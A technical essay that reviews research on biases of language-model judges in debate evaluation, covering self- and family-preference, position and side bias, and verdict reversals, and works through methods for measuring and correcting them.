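The stated author of a text can also affect a judge's score more than the actual author does. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges rated selections that they or other models had made, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference was not significant once the researchers accounted for quality and for how strict each judge was. When they added labels, some of them false, the label changed the average score on one measure by more than half a point, while the true source changed it by less than a tenth of a point. A judge's own selections averaged 5.16 with the label "self" and 4.60 with the label "other", and other models' selections averaged 5.09 and 4.52.

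It is therefore worth removing the debaters' names from a transcript, along with any passage where a debater names its developer. But this doesn't make a debater's style any less predictable to a judge from the same model family.

### Is the judge's own text better?

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own response. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with tasks such as maths and code, and found that stronger models preferred their own answers mainly because those answers were better.

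Open questions need another standard of quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used three other models as "gold judges" and compared their verdicts with those of the judge being tested. If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons and the gold judges pick that answer in 60%, the excess is 10 percentage points. However, the gold judges are models too, and may share a bias with the judge being tested. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) instead used ratings from human experts to adjust for quality, and still found that judges favoured their own families.

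Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. Judges are often unsure about questions they answered badly, and their guesses on those questions can look like favouritism. Suppose a judge picks winners by tossing a coin, and its own answers deserve to win only 20% of the time. It would pick its own answer in 50% of comparisons, so it would seem to have a self-preference of 30 points although it has none.

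The researchers reproduced four earlier experiments with a baseline that accounts for this:

1. They took a question on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer from another model.
2. They recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer over the reference.
3. They replaced the judge's answer with a wrong or inferior answer from a third model and recorded the probability again.
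4. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

The judge faces an equally hard question both times, but only the first comparison includes its own text. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
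| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 38.4% | 26.7% | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained, and the results of half the experiments were no longer statistically significant. In the summary task that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for inferior summaries by other models.

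The average combines tasks with different results. Almost none of the measured effect remained on maths problems, but about a fifth remained on open-ended instructions and about a third on truthfulness. Debates have more in common with those last two tasks. The larger Qwen models also kept a clear preference on several tasks, so using a stronger judge may not solve the problem.

This baseline could miss family preference. Many of the models belonged to the same few families, and if another model from the judge's family wrote the substitute answer, any preference for that family would raise both probabilities and cancel out. The test also covers only answers that deserved to lose, but a small bonus matters most when two debaters are equally good.

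### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked at pairs of answers that were close in quality. Twenty models each answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

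Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. A vote for its own answer counted only if the judge chose it in both orders. Some judges are less consistent than others, so the researchers subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers, choosing them 19.3% of the time, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

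Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Thirteen could reliably tell good answers from bad ones, and of these 13, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers and three were neutral. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a capable judge is impartial, or that its bias will be towards its own text.

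The weak point is the definition of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap that counted as a tie. The baseline also leaves out how the other 19 judges scored LongCat's answers. If they also scored those answers higher than GPT-5 and Gemini did, part of LongCat's apparent bias is a preference that most judges share.

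Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four models that strongly favoured themselves. They asked each judge to pick a winner on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that won most of them won overall. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. Step-by-step reasoning helped less and sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Roytburg and colleagues also got inconsistent results from it.

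### Four families judge each other

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on family preference. It compares different judges' verdicts on the same family's text, which the test of 20 models did not do. The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Most evaluators would now choose newer models, and the texts were chatbot answers to general prompts, not debate speeches.

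Four judges, one from each model family, compared the families' answers to 194 prompts. Each judge compared all six pairings of answers to each prompt in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own answers, so any preference for its own family would be for text written by other models in that family.

An answer got 1 point if the judge chose it in both orders, 0 if the judge rejected it in both, and 0.5 if the two verdicts conflicted. Ties counted as half a win. A family's support from a judge is its average points per comparison.

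#### The correction for quality

The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average support of 0.620, and answers from the other three families 0.460. This gap of 0.160 probably overstates its family preference, because judges from the other families also favoured Qwen's answers, giving them 0.544 on average. Qwen's answers were probably better, so only the difference of 0.076 between 0.620 and 0.544 needs another explanation.

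The same step shows that the Yi judge favoured its own family. It gave Yi answers 0.497, which is 0.076 more than the 0.421 they got from the other judges. The first comparison did not show this preference because the Yi judge gave other families' answers a similar score, 0.501.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Uncorrected gap | Support from other judges | Corrected lift |
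|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

Llama's lift is 0.034 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The uncorrected gaps had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of each family's answers, so they mostly measured quality. The correction changes which judges look biased, but the average over the four families stays at 0.067 because the adjustments for stronger and weaker families cancel out.

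The corrected lift still slightly overstates how far a related judge departs from a neutral one, because the other judges aren't neutral either. When a Qwen answer competes with a Yi answer, the Yi judge is related to the opponent. If every judge adds d to its relatives' support, the Qwen judge raises Qwen's support by d against all three opponents, while each of the other judges lowers it by d against one of the three. The lift is therefore d + d/3, so a lift of 0.067 means that d is about 0.05, and a related judge gives its relatives about five extra wins in every 100 comparisons.

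#### How solid is the result?

Awuni and colleagues adjusted for the answers' quality, length and similarity of style, and the effect did not shrink. They also had people choose between the two answers in each of 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and adding their verdicts to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. A second run with smaller, uncompressed judge models gave an average lift of 0.066. They then tried 72 variations of the analysis, such as different prompts and ways of handling ties, and all produced a positive lift, between 0.039 and 0.231.

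Coin-tossing could still explain some of the lift, though. A judge that chose at random would give every family 0.5. If the Yi judge did that, Yi's lift would be 0.5 − 0.421, or 0.079, almost exactly what the researchers found, so the averages alone can't rule it out. Randomness could account for about half of Gemma's lift, but not all of it, because the Gemma judge gave its own family more than 0.5. These judges were not very reliable, matching the human consensus 57.1% of the time and picking a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed.

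Conflicting verdicts always count as 0.5, which can also hide a preference. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs where a judge's two verdicts matched, the average lift was 0.211. They don't treat this as a better estimate, because it leaves out most of the verdicts from the least consistent judges.

#### Predictability

The researchers also measured how well each judge could predict the answers. Judges assigned a typical word fragment a probability of about 50% in text from their own family, compared with 25% in text from other families. They tended to prefer the more predictable answer. When the analysis included predictability, the link between sharing a judge's family and getting its support became 61% weaker but remained statistically significant.

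This result supports the explanation that Wataoka and colleagues proposed, and extends it from a model's own text to text from other models in its family. It doesn't prove that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Models in the judge's family may write text that is both easier for the judge to predict and better by its standards, perhaps because they and the judge learned from similar examples. To separate the effects of predictability and quality, an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing how good it is.

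#### What it does to the results

Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each family as their reference. Switching to a panel that included a judge related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the outcomes. That figure overestimates favouritism, because any change in the panel alters some results. For example, removing one family's judge from the reference panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

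In a panel of three that decides by majority, the related judge affects the result only when the other two disagree. If they disagree in 30% of debates, and the related judge is five percentage points more likely to vote for the debater from its own family, that debater gains roughly 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 extra wins per 100 debates. Ordinary disagreement between judges probably explains much of the 18.5%. But the bias always favours the same debater, so holding more debates won't average it out, and 1.5 points can be enough to change the order of two evenly matched models.

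### A test with trained characters

Developers now train models to have particular characters, which could give a judge another reason to favour some texts. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of the model that wrote a story when it came from their own family.

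Favouritism matters more than harshness in a debate because it changes the gap between the debaters' scores. It was the smaller effect in Garg's test, which is mildly reassuring because stories are closer to debate speeches than maths answers are. This also fits Awuni and colleagues' finding of a consistent but modest family preference.

### Which judges to leave out

The clearest rule is that no model should judge a debate it takes part in. Chang and Chang's scheme for assigning judges did not rule this out. Even a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to vote against its own answers in the test of 20 models, would be a poor judge of its own debates, because a bias against one debater also distorts the result.

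The evaluator should also leave out judges from either debater's family when comparable judges are available. For a debate between a GPT model and a Claude model, this rules out judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. Including one judge from each family is a weaker solution, because their preferences cancel only if they are equally strong, and the lifts in Awuni and colleagues' experiment ranged from 0.034 to 0.084. On a panel of three, if each of these two judges votes for the debater from its own family, the third judge alone decides the debate.

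Models from different families can still be related. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes research on "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model that learned from text written by the judge itself, by its ancestor or descendant, or by another model in its family. A debater from one company may have learned its style from another company's model, and developers rarely disclose enough for an evaluator to know. The Decoder reports that Goel and colleagues found judges tend to favour models that make similar errors to their own, which suggests an even wider definition of relatedness.

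When the relationships are unknown, an evaluator can look for their effects. If the judge models provide probabilities, the evaluator can check whether one debater's speeches are much more predictable to one judge than to the others. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording this as a warning sign. If the judges provide only verdicts, the evaluator can still use the correction that Awuni and colleagues used for Qwen. For example, if Claude debaters win 58% of their debates under a Claude judge and 52% of the same debates under the other judges, the Claude judge favours them by six percentage points more than the rest do. The evaluator should also check that this judge isn't just more random than the others, for example by having it judge some debates more than once.

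Excluding judges from the same model family as a debater may remove the most accurate judge, and a replacement that makes many more mistakes could do more harm than a bonus of 1.5 wins per 100. In that case, the evaluator can keep the related judge, report the results with and without it, and treat a debate as undecided if that judge's vote changes the winner.

In a tournament with debaters from every major family, any fixed panel will include a judge from the same family as some debater. The evaluator can choose a different panel for each debate, but some panels will be stricter than others, so a debater's points won't be comparable across debates. Counting wins or margins instead avoids most of this problem. A fixed panel with exactly one judge from each family is simpler.

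If both debaters are copies of one model, as in Chang's experiment, a judge from the same family should favour them about equally. This is less certain if the debaters are different models from that family, because the judge may find the newer one's style more familiar.

### Why a role swap doesn't help

Swapping the debaters' roles does not remove family preference. Averaging A's margins over the two roles, as in Chang's debate, cancels the role effect and leaves A's advantage, *a*. If a judge from A's model family adds a bonus *f* to A's score in both roles, the average becomes *a* + *f*.

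If two debaters are equally good, but A gets a one-point self-preference bonus and one role carries a half-point advantage, A wins by 1.5 points in that role and by 0.5 in the other. Because A still wins after the swap, the verdict looks trustworthy, but it depends entirely on the bonus.

A side swap has the same limitation, because each debater keeps its style when it defends the opposite answer. It does help separate family preference from a bias that resembles it. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that judges give higher scores to arguments they agree with, including in debates. If a debater always defends the side that judges from its own family favour, this bias can look like family preference. When the debaters swap sides, the benefit of the judge's agreement moves to the opponent, while any family bonus stays with the same debater.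 To measure that bonus, the evaluator has to keep the debate the same and change the judge.

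## What does swapping the debaters show?

A role swap can't reveal family preference, but it can reveal a bias that stays with the role, such as a judge's tendency to favour whichever case it reads first. "Swapping the debaters" can mean four different exchanges, and each one tests for something different:

| What the evaluator exchanges | What it can reveal | Needs a new debate? |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which the judge reads two finished cases | Position bias | No |
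| The debaters' labels, such as A and B | A preference for one label | No |
| Who speaks first in the debate | An advantage from opening or closing | Yes |
| Which answer each debater defends | Side bias, or an answer that is easier to defend | Yes |

Reading order and labels are part of the prompt, so the evaluator can change them and score the same text again. Chang's swap in SocraSynth was of this kind. Changing the speaking order or the sides requires the debaters to argue again, because both are part of the debate itself. In a debate with several rounds, for example, B's second speech answers A's first, so moving B's speeches to the top of the transcript would leave B rebutting points that nobody has made yet.

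Prompts often give the label A to whichever case comes first, so a judge that always picks the first case gives the same verdicts as one that always picks the letter A. Scoring both orders cancels either bias, but an evaluator must sometimes put the case labeled B first to find out which one the judge has.

### Four effects in one set of debates

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for these effects. It used debates between people on debate.org, where audience votes decided the winner. The side against the motion often spoke last, and the last speaker won 67.5% of the time, so a judge that always picked the last speaker would have looked fairly accurate.

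The researchers built a balanced set of 1,300 debates. Each side opened half of them and won half of the debates it opened. A judge that ignored speaking order would pick the side for the motion about equally often whether it opened or closed.

GPT-3.5 tended to favour the side that closed the debate. With the labels A and B, it picked the side for the motion in 61% of the debates which that side closed, and in 33% of those which the other side closed. It also favoured the answer listed second in the prompt, and label B over label A. With the labels 1 and −1, it picked −1 about 76% of the time. When the researchers shuffled both the labels and the order of the answers, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the side for the motion, while GPT-4's remaining bias was less obvious.

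These models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current judges from the size of each effect. The closing effect also comes from comparing different debates. Confirming it would have required the same people to debate the same motion again with the other side speaking last.

### A worked example

Suppose A argues better than B by 1 point. Defending the "pro" side, the side for the motion, is worth 2 points to whoever does it, and speaking first is worth 1.5. If these effects simply add up, A's margins over B are:

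| | A speaks first | A speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| **A defends pro** | 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| **A defends con** | 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 |

If an evaluator swaps only the speaking order and A always defends pro, A wins the two debates by 4.5 and 1.5 points. Its average margin is 3 points, but 2 of them come from defending pro. If the evaluator swaps only the sides and A always speaks first, the average is 2.5 points, including 1.5 for speaking first. The average of all four debates is 1 point, which is A's real advantage.

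The four debates also show the size of the side and speaking-order effects. A's average margin is 3 on the pro side and −1 on the con side, so the effect of arguing pro is half the difference, or 2. A's average margin is 2.5 when speaking first and −0.5 when speaking second, so the effect of speaking first is 1.5.

A design with fewer debates swaps side and speaking order together. A defends pro and speaks first in one debate, then defends con and speaks second in the other. A's margins are 4.5 and −2.5, which again average 1. Two debates are enough to compare the debaters, but they can't separate the effect of side from the effect of speaking order. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban used this design but required a model to win both debates, so A would get no credit here despite being the better debater.

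Someone ranking debaters would want to remove the 2 points for the side, while someone trying to find which answer has the better case would keep them and remove the effect of A's skill instead. But those 2 points may also include the judge's prior agreement with the pro side, and swapping the debaters can't separate that agreement from the strength of the evidence.

### When the effects don't add up

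A debater may be good on only one side. If we ignore speaking order, and A's case is worth 8 points as pro and 4 as con while B's is worth 5 on either side, A wins by 3 as pro and loses by 1 as con. The example above gives the same margins without the speaking effect, 1 + 2 and 1 − 2, but there the pro side was easier for everyone. The average margin is still 1, but "A is better by 1 point" poorly describes a debater that is much better than B on one side and worse on the other.

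Having each model debate a copy of itself can tell these two cases apart, which more debates between A and B can't do. If pro is easier for every model, it will win by 2 in both self-debates. If A is a specialist, pro will win by 4 when A debates itself, and B's debate with itself will be a draw.

Limits on the scoring scale can also distort the average. If the judge's scale reduces the largest margin in the table from 4.5 to 3, the average of the four debates falls from 1 to about 0.6. Either debater may also happen to argue better in the new debate, so the evaluator needs many topics, or several debates on each, before treating a difference between two margins as an effect of the swap.

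### Does it matter who speaks first?

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to judge debates about COVID-19 and climate claims. One debater defended the correct verdict on each claim and the other defended the wrong one. GPT-4o's accuracy depended on whether the debater with the correct verdict spoke first. Speaking order had less effect on Qwen, the weaker judge.

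Speaking order may also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so most chose the first speaker in both cases. In most of the debates, one side used deliberate rhetorical tricks. Among the 72 people who read debates without tricks, the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%.

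The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The correct side spoke first in two and second in the other two, which the researchers describe as balanced. Among the participants who explained their choices, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. The last two stories share a speaking order but differ by 22 points, as much as the whole gap between 63% and 41%. That gap could come from speaking order, from two harder mysteries, or from both. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of difficulty.

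If the effect is real, it also matters for panels, because evaluators often check them against human verdicts. An evaluator who shows people every debate in only one order may get verdicts that favor the first speaker, and then rate a panel more highly for having the same bias.

Speaking first can give a debater an advantage even if the judge is unbiased. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of one strong and two weak models that spoke in turn and settled on a majority answer. The strong model had 21 percentage points more influence on that answer when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group was also more accurate. This measures influence on the other speakers, not bias in a judge. Debaters with assigned sides can't change their minds in the same way, but the opener can still choose definitions and examples that the opponent has to address. A new debate with the speaking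 order swapped therefore measures the combined effect of how the order changes the arguments and how the judge reacts to the order.

### Does the side matter?

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with 15 real appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 judge set-ups, combining different models and reasoning settings, decided who should win. Suttle and Lillis drew the advocates at random, so no model consistently had the easier side.

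Both the advocate and the side affected who won. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more persuasive one won between about 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the advocates had seen only the facts of the case, every judge significantly preferred one party, whoever argued for it, in at least 7 of the 15 cases, and one judge did so in 14. Such a preference may be reasonable, since one party can have the better case even when experts disagree, but it would badly distort a comparison of two advocates who never swapped sides.

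### How many reversals can noise explain?

A judge may change its verdict after an order swap even if the order has no effect on it, because models draw their words partly at random. Suppose a judge picks a given text with probability *p* each time, whichever order it sees, and the two verdicts are independent. The verdict changes if the judge picks that text and then the other one, or the other way round:

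reversal rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.9, the judge reverses 18% of its verdicts. At 0.7 it reverses 42%, and at 0.5, where its verdict is random, it reverses 50%. The reversal rate can't exceed 50%, because 2p(1 − p) equals ½ − ½(2p − 1)², and a square is never negative. The same limit applies when *p* differs between debates, because the overall rate is then an average of rates that are each at most 50%.

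Awuni and colleagues used this limit to check their four judges, whose overall reversal rate was 55.4%. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, Yi 53.4%, Llama 47.3% and Qwen 42.1%. Noise of this simple kind can't produce Gemma's rate. Coin-tossing on 1,164 pairs would usually give a rate between about 47% and 53%, so Yi's is only just outside that range.

A slightly more general formula shows what a rate above 50% means. Let *a* be the probability that the judge picks a given text when it comes first, and *b* the probability when the same text comes second. Then

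reversal rate = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b = ½ − ½(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

This exceeds ½ only if *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so that the text is likely to win from one position and lose from the other. In the extreme case, the judge ignores the content and picks the first text with probability *q*. The rate is then q² + (1 − q)², and Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88. A judge that picked the second text 88% of the time would have the same rate, but the panel as a whole chose the first answer in 77.8% of its judgments, which suggests that Gemma favors the first text.

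A judge that reverses fewer than 50% of its verdicts after a swap can still be biased by position. For example, one judge might have a firm view on 70 of 100 debates and pick the first speaker in the other 30. It would reverse 30% of its verdicts, all because of position. Another judge might ignore position but pick its usual favourite in each debate only 82% of the time, and it would also reverse about 30%. An evaluator can tell them apart by having each judge score every debate twice in the same order. The first judge will repeat all its verdicts, while the second will again change about 30%.

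### Which way do the reversals go?

The direction of the reversals is informative too. Suttle and Lillis presented some of their legal cases again with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Across the 20 judge set-ups, the outcome changed in 11% to 58% of cases. They also report how often each judge chose the party it saw first. Together, these two figures show how often a judge chose the first party both times and how often it chose the second party both times:

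| Judge | Verdicts reversed | Choices for the party shown first | First party both times | Second party both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 51.3% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 18.1% | 43.5% | 3% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 30% | 28% |

Nearly all of Mistral's reversals favoured the party presented second, while GPT-5-nano's went both ways about equally, as they would if it were choosing at random. GPT-5-nano's rate is 57.8% rather than 50%, but the published proportions imply only about 116 pairs, few enough that random choices could produce that rate.

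Suttle and Lillis found a significant preference for one position in eight of the 20 set-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly missed the threshold for significance, probably because their test counted every choice. When a judge picks the same party in both orders, it chooses each position once, which makes a preference harder to detect. Claude changed its pick when the order was swapped in roughly 21 cases, and in about 18 of them it chose the party it saw second both times. A judge with no position preference would produce a split that uneven less than once in 500 tests.

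The researchers ran the judges on the facts alone to see how stable their answers were. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two thinking budgets, gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two such runs would disagree up to 14.7% of the time under the noise formula, more than the 11.2% that changed after the swap, so noise could account for all of Gemini's reversals. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so noise could explain a reversal rate of up to 5.8%, far below the 18.1% that changed after the swap. The comparison is rough because a judge may be less stable when it reads arguments for both parties than when it reads only the facts. Repeating the full prompt in the same order would be a better baseline.

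### What to do with a reversed verdict

Suppose a panel scores 100 debates in both orders. Debater A wins in both orders 42 times and B wins in both 28 times. In the other 30 debates the winner changes. The evaluator can call each of those a tie, average the two sets of scores, or discard them, and A's win rate depends on the choice:

| Rule | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Count each reversed debate as half a win | (42 + 15) / 100 = 57% |
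| Average the scores, if the averages favour B in 20 of the 30 | (42 + 10) / 100 = 52% |
| Discard the reversed debates | 42 / 70 = 60% |

Counting reversed verdicts as ties removes the effect of a judge that only follows position. It also removes any real preference the judge had in those debates and pulls every win rate towards 50%. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so even a debater that won every consistent verdict would finish with a win rate of only about 61%. Two debaters can therefore look evenly matched just because the judge is unstable. The same rule lowered accuracy in Soumik's LLMBar tests.

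Averaging the results from the two orders keeps more information. If A wins by 5 points in one order and loses by 1 in the other, the average is a 2-point win. Averaging cancels position bias completely only if the bias adds the same number of points in both orders, which may not hold near the ends of the scale. It also lets tiny differences decide close debates, so small differences in the judge's scores have to be meaningful. Averaging needs scores or probabilities, because if the judge only names a winner, a win and a loss average to a tie.

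Discarding debates where the swap changes the verdict makes the sample unrepresentative. Close contests tend to disappear, so the gap between the debaters grows. In a mixed panel, the more consistent judges also gain influence. For example, Qwen would keep 58% of its verdicts and Gemma 21%. This is one reason Awuni and colleagues didn't rely on the much higher family preference they found among consistent pairs. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a considered verdict, because a judge choosing at random would pick the same winner in both orders half the time.

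Averaging is usually the best of these rules for ranking debaters, provided that the evaluator also reports how many verdicts changed. A high rate of changed verdicts is a reason to replace the judge, whichever rule the evaluator uses.

An evaluator can also try to prevent reversals. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested a prompt that let judges answer "equal" and made them reflect on each criterion separately. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%. A disagreement meant that the winner changed or that the judge said "equal" in only one order. A judge that always said "equal" would get a perfect score on this measure, so evaluators also need to report the share of pairs that still have a clear winner.

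### Why studies disagree about position bias

Some studies report that position bias has almost vanished, and others that order still changes half of a judge's verdicts. These studies often measure different things. Soumik's figures of at most 0.04 show only a judge's overall lean towards one position, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. By that measure, GPT-5-nano in the legal test would score about 0.03 and look unbiased, although its reversal rate, which counts every changed verdict, was 57.8%.

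How often a verdict flips also depends on the texts being compared. The study of summaries gave all four summarising models the same length limit, and the resulting summaries were very alike. The study suggests that judges rely on position when they can't find a difference in quality. That would also explain why Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4 much more consistent on pairs of clearly unequal quality than on close ones. But similar wording did not predict well which pairs would flip. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs that flipped averaged 0.876 and the stable pairs 0.868. Two debate speeches can also be worded very differently and still be equally good.

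The layout of the prompt can change the direction of the bias. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge in the summary study favoured the summary next to the original article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the summary in first position in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the one in second position in both. When the article came last, it chose the second position in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first. The motion or the scoring criteria in a debate prompt might have the same effect as the article, so an evaluator should measure reversals with the exact prompt that the panel will use.

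The reversal rate also varies by judge. In the legal test, the six set-ups that used large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reversed between 11% and 18% of their verdicts, while the small models reversed between 22% and 58%. Yang, Hou and Yang found that more accurate judges reversed less. Subramanian found that newer models do even better on questions with right answers. Results on such questions probably overstate how well a model judges debates, because a wrong answer to a factual question contains an error to find, while the weaker side of a policy debate may have none.

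## Do the scores measure argument quality?

A judge can give consistent verdicts without measuring argument quality. In an experiment by Ocampo and colleagues, the small open model Mistral-7B compared 13,952 pairs of arguments three times and gave the same answer for each pair every time. With the plainest prompt, it agreed with human raters on 27% of the pairs, less often than random guessing would.

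The right thing to score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a debater says that a city should build a tram line because a tram cut traffic by 40% in a similar city. The reasoning is fairly good, but the debater made up the 40%. A judge of logical strength who can't check the figure might reasonably score the argument highly. A judge of persuasiveness should score it highly because most listeners would find it convincing, whether or not the figure is real. A judge looking for the truth should mark it down for the made-up figure.

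Each target also needs its own check. To test whether the scores measure logical strength, the evaluator can compare them with careful readers' assessments of the reasoning. For persuasiveness, the evaluator can compare them with an audience's reaction, and for truth, with an answer key. Researchers usually divide argument quality into three parts, and truth isn't one of them, so a panel could score all three accurately and still pick the debater who is wrong.

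### Short arguments

Ocampo and colleagues tried to measure logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality separately. They used short arguments on 20 topics from the 2020 collection by Gienapp and colleagues. For each pair of arguments, one paid online worker had judged which was better on each of the three qualities, or called a tie. Twelve open models from five families answered the same questions. All 12 models are now old, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

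Llama-70B performed best, with three of the workers' verdicts in its prompt as examples. The table compares it with the runner-up and with two baselines that ignore the arguments. The figures are averages over the three kinds of quality.

| | Agreement with workers | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, with examples | 52.9% | 0.477 | 0.327 |
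| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 50.8% | 0.466 | 0.319 |
| Always answering "A" | 46.9% | 0.121 | 0.081 |
| Random guessing | 35.8% | −0.014 | −0.009 |

Llama's agreement is only six points higher than a judge would get by always answering "A". Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that most checks of judge models rely on raw agreement like this, without correcting for chance.

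Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.493 for Llama and call it moderate, but their kappas are not on the usual scale, and always answering "A" gets about 0.43 on theirs. The ordinary kappa must be much lower. The workers chose A in about 47% of comparisons, B in about 40% and a tie in 13%. If Llama used the three answers in the same proportions, chance agreement would be 0.47² + 0.40² + 0.13², which is about 0.40, and the ordinary kappa would be (0.53 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), which is about 0.22.

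The rankings are more encouraging. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.327 means that Llama and the workers ranked about 66% of pairs in the same order. Each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so some of the mistakes in single verdicts cancel out, unless the judge's mistakes all go the same way. Mistral-22B agreed with the workers on about 43% of pairs, but it chose B so often that its verdicts carried little information about the arguments, and its ranking correlated slightly negatively with the workers' ranking.

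#### Is the gap due to noise in the human labels?

Only one worker labeled each pair, so nobody knows how often two workers would have agreed. The labels may also contain a position bias. Workers picked A more often than B, but they should have picked each about equally often if the order of the arguments was random.

The models' agreement with each other gives an indirect clue. Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.829 with Qwen's, but Llama's had a correlation of only 0.473 with the workers' scores and Qwen's only 0.463. Suppose that noise is the whole explanation, so that the models and the workers all measure the same quality and make independent errors. The correlation between the scores of two separate crowds of workers would then be

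(0.473 × 0.463) / 0.829 = 0.26

That would be very low for scores based on 22 comparisons per argument. More likely, the two models share standards, or biases, that the workers don't. A second set of labels from new workers would test this. If the two crowds' scores had a correlation of 0.7, for example, noise could explain only a small part of the gap.

#### One quality or three?

Llama's verdicts matched the workers' 53.0% of the time on logic, 52.8% on rhetoric and 53.0% on dialectical quality. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that none of the three was harder to judge than the others. But the figures would be just as similar if Llama, the workers or both had decided which argument was better overall and given that answer to all three questions. A "logic" score would then mostly reflect a general impression.

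To test whether a judge can tell the qualities apart, an evaluator can use arguments that are good in one way and bad in another, like the one against the death penalty that was logically sound but ignored the obvious objection. The judge should give that argument a high score for logic and a low one for dialectical quality. Until a panel passes a test like this, it is safer to report one overall score than three that may all measure the same thing.

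### Whole speeches

The arguments in that dataset are much shorter than a debate speech. Sternlicht and colleagues used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. The speeches averaged about 600 words, and expert debaters gave 152 of them. The rest came from six automatic systems, including the early language model GPT-2 and Project Debater, which IBM built to debate people. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was "a good opening speech to support the topic".

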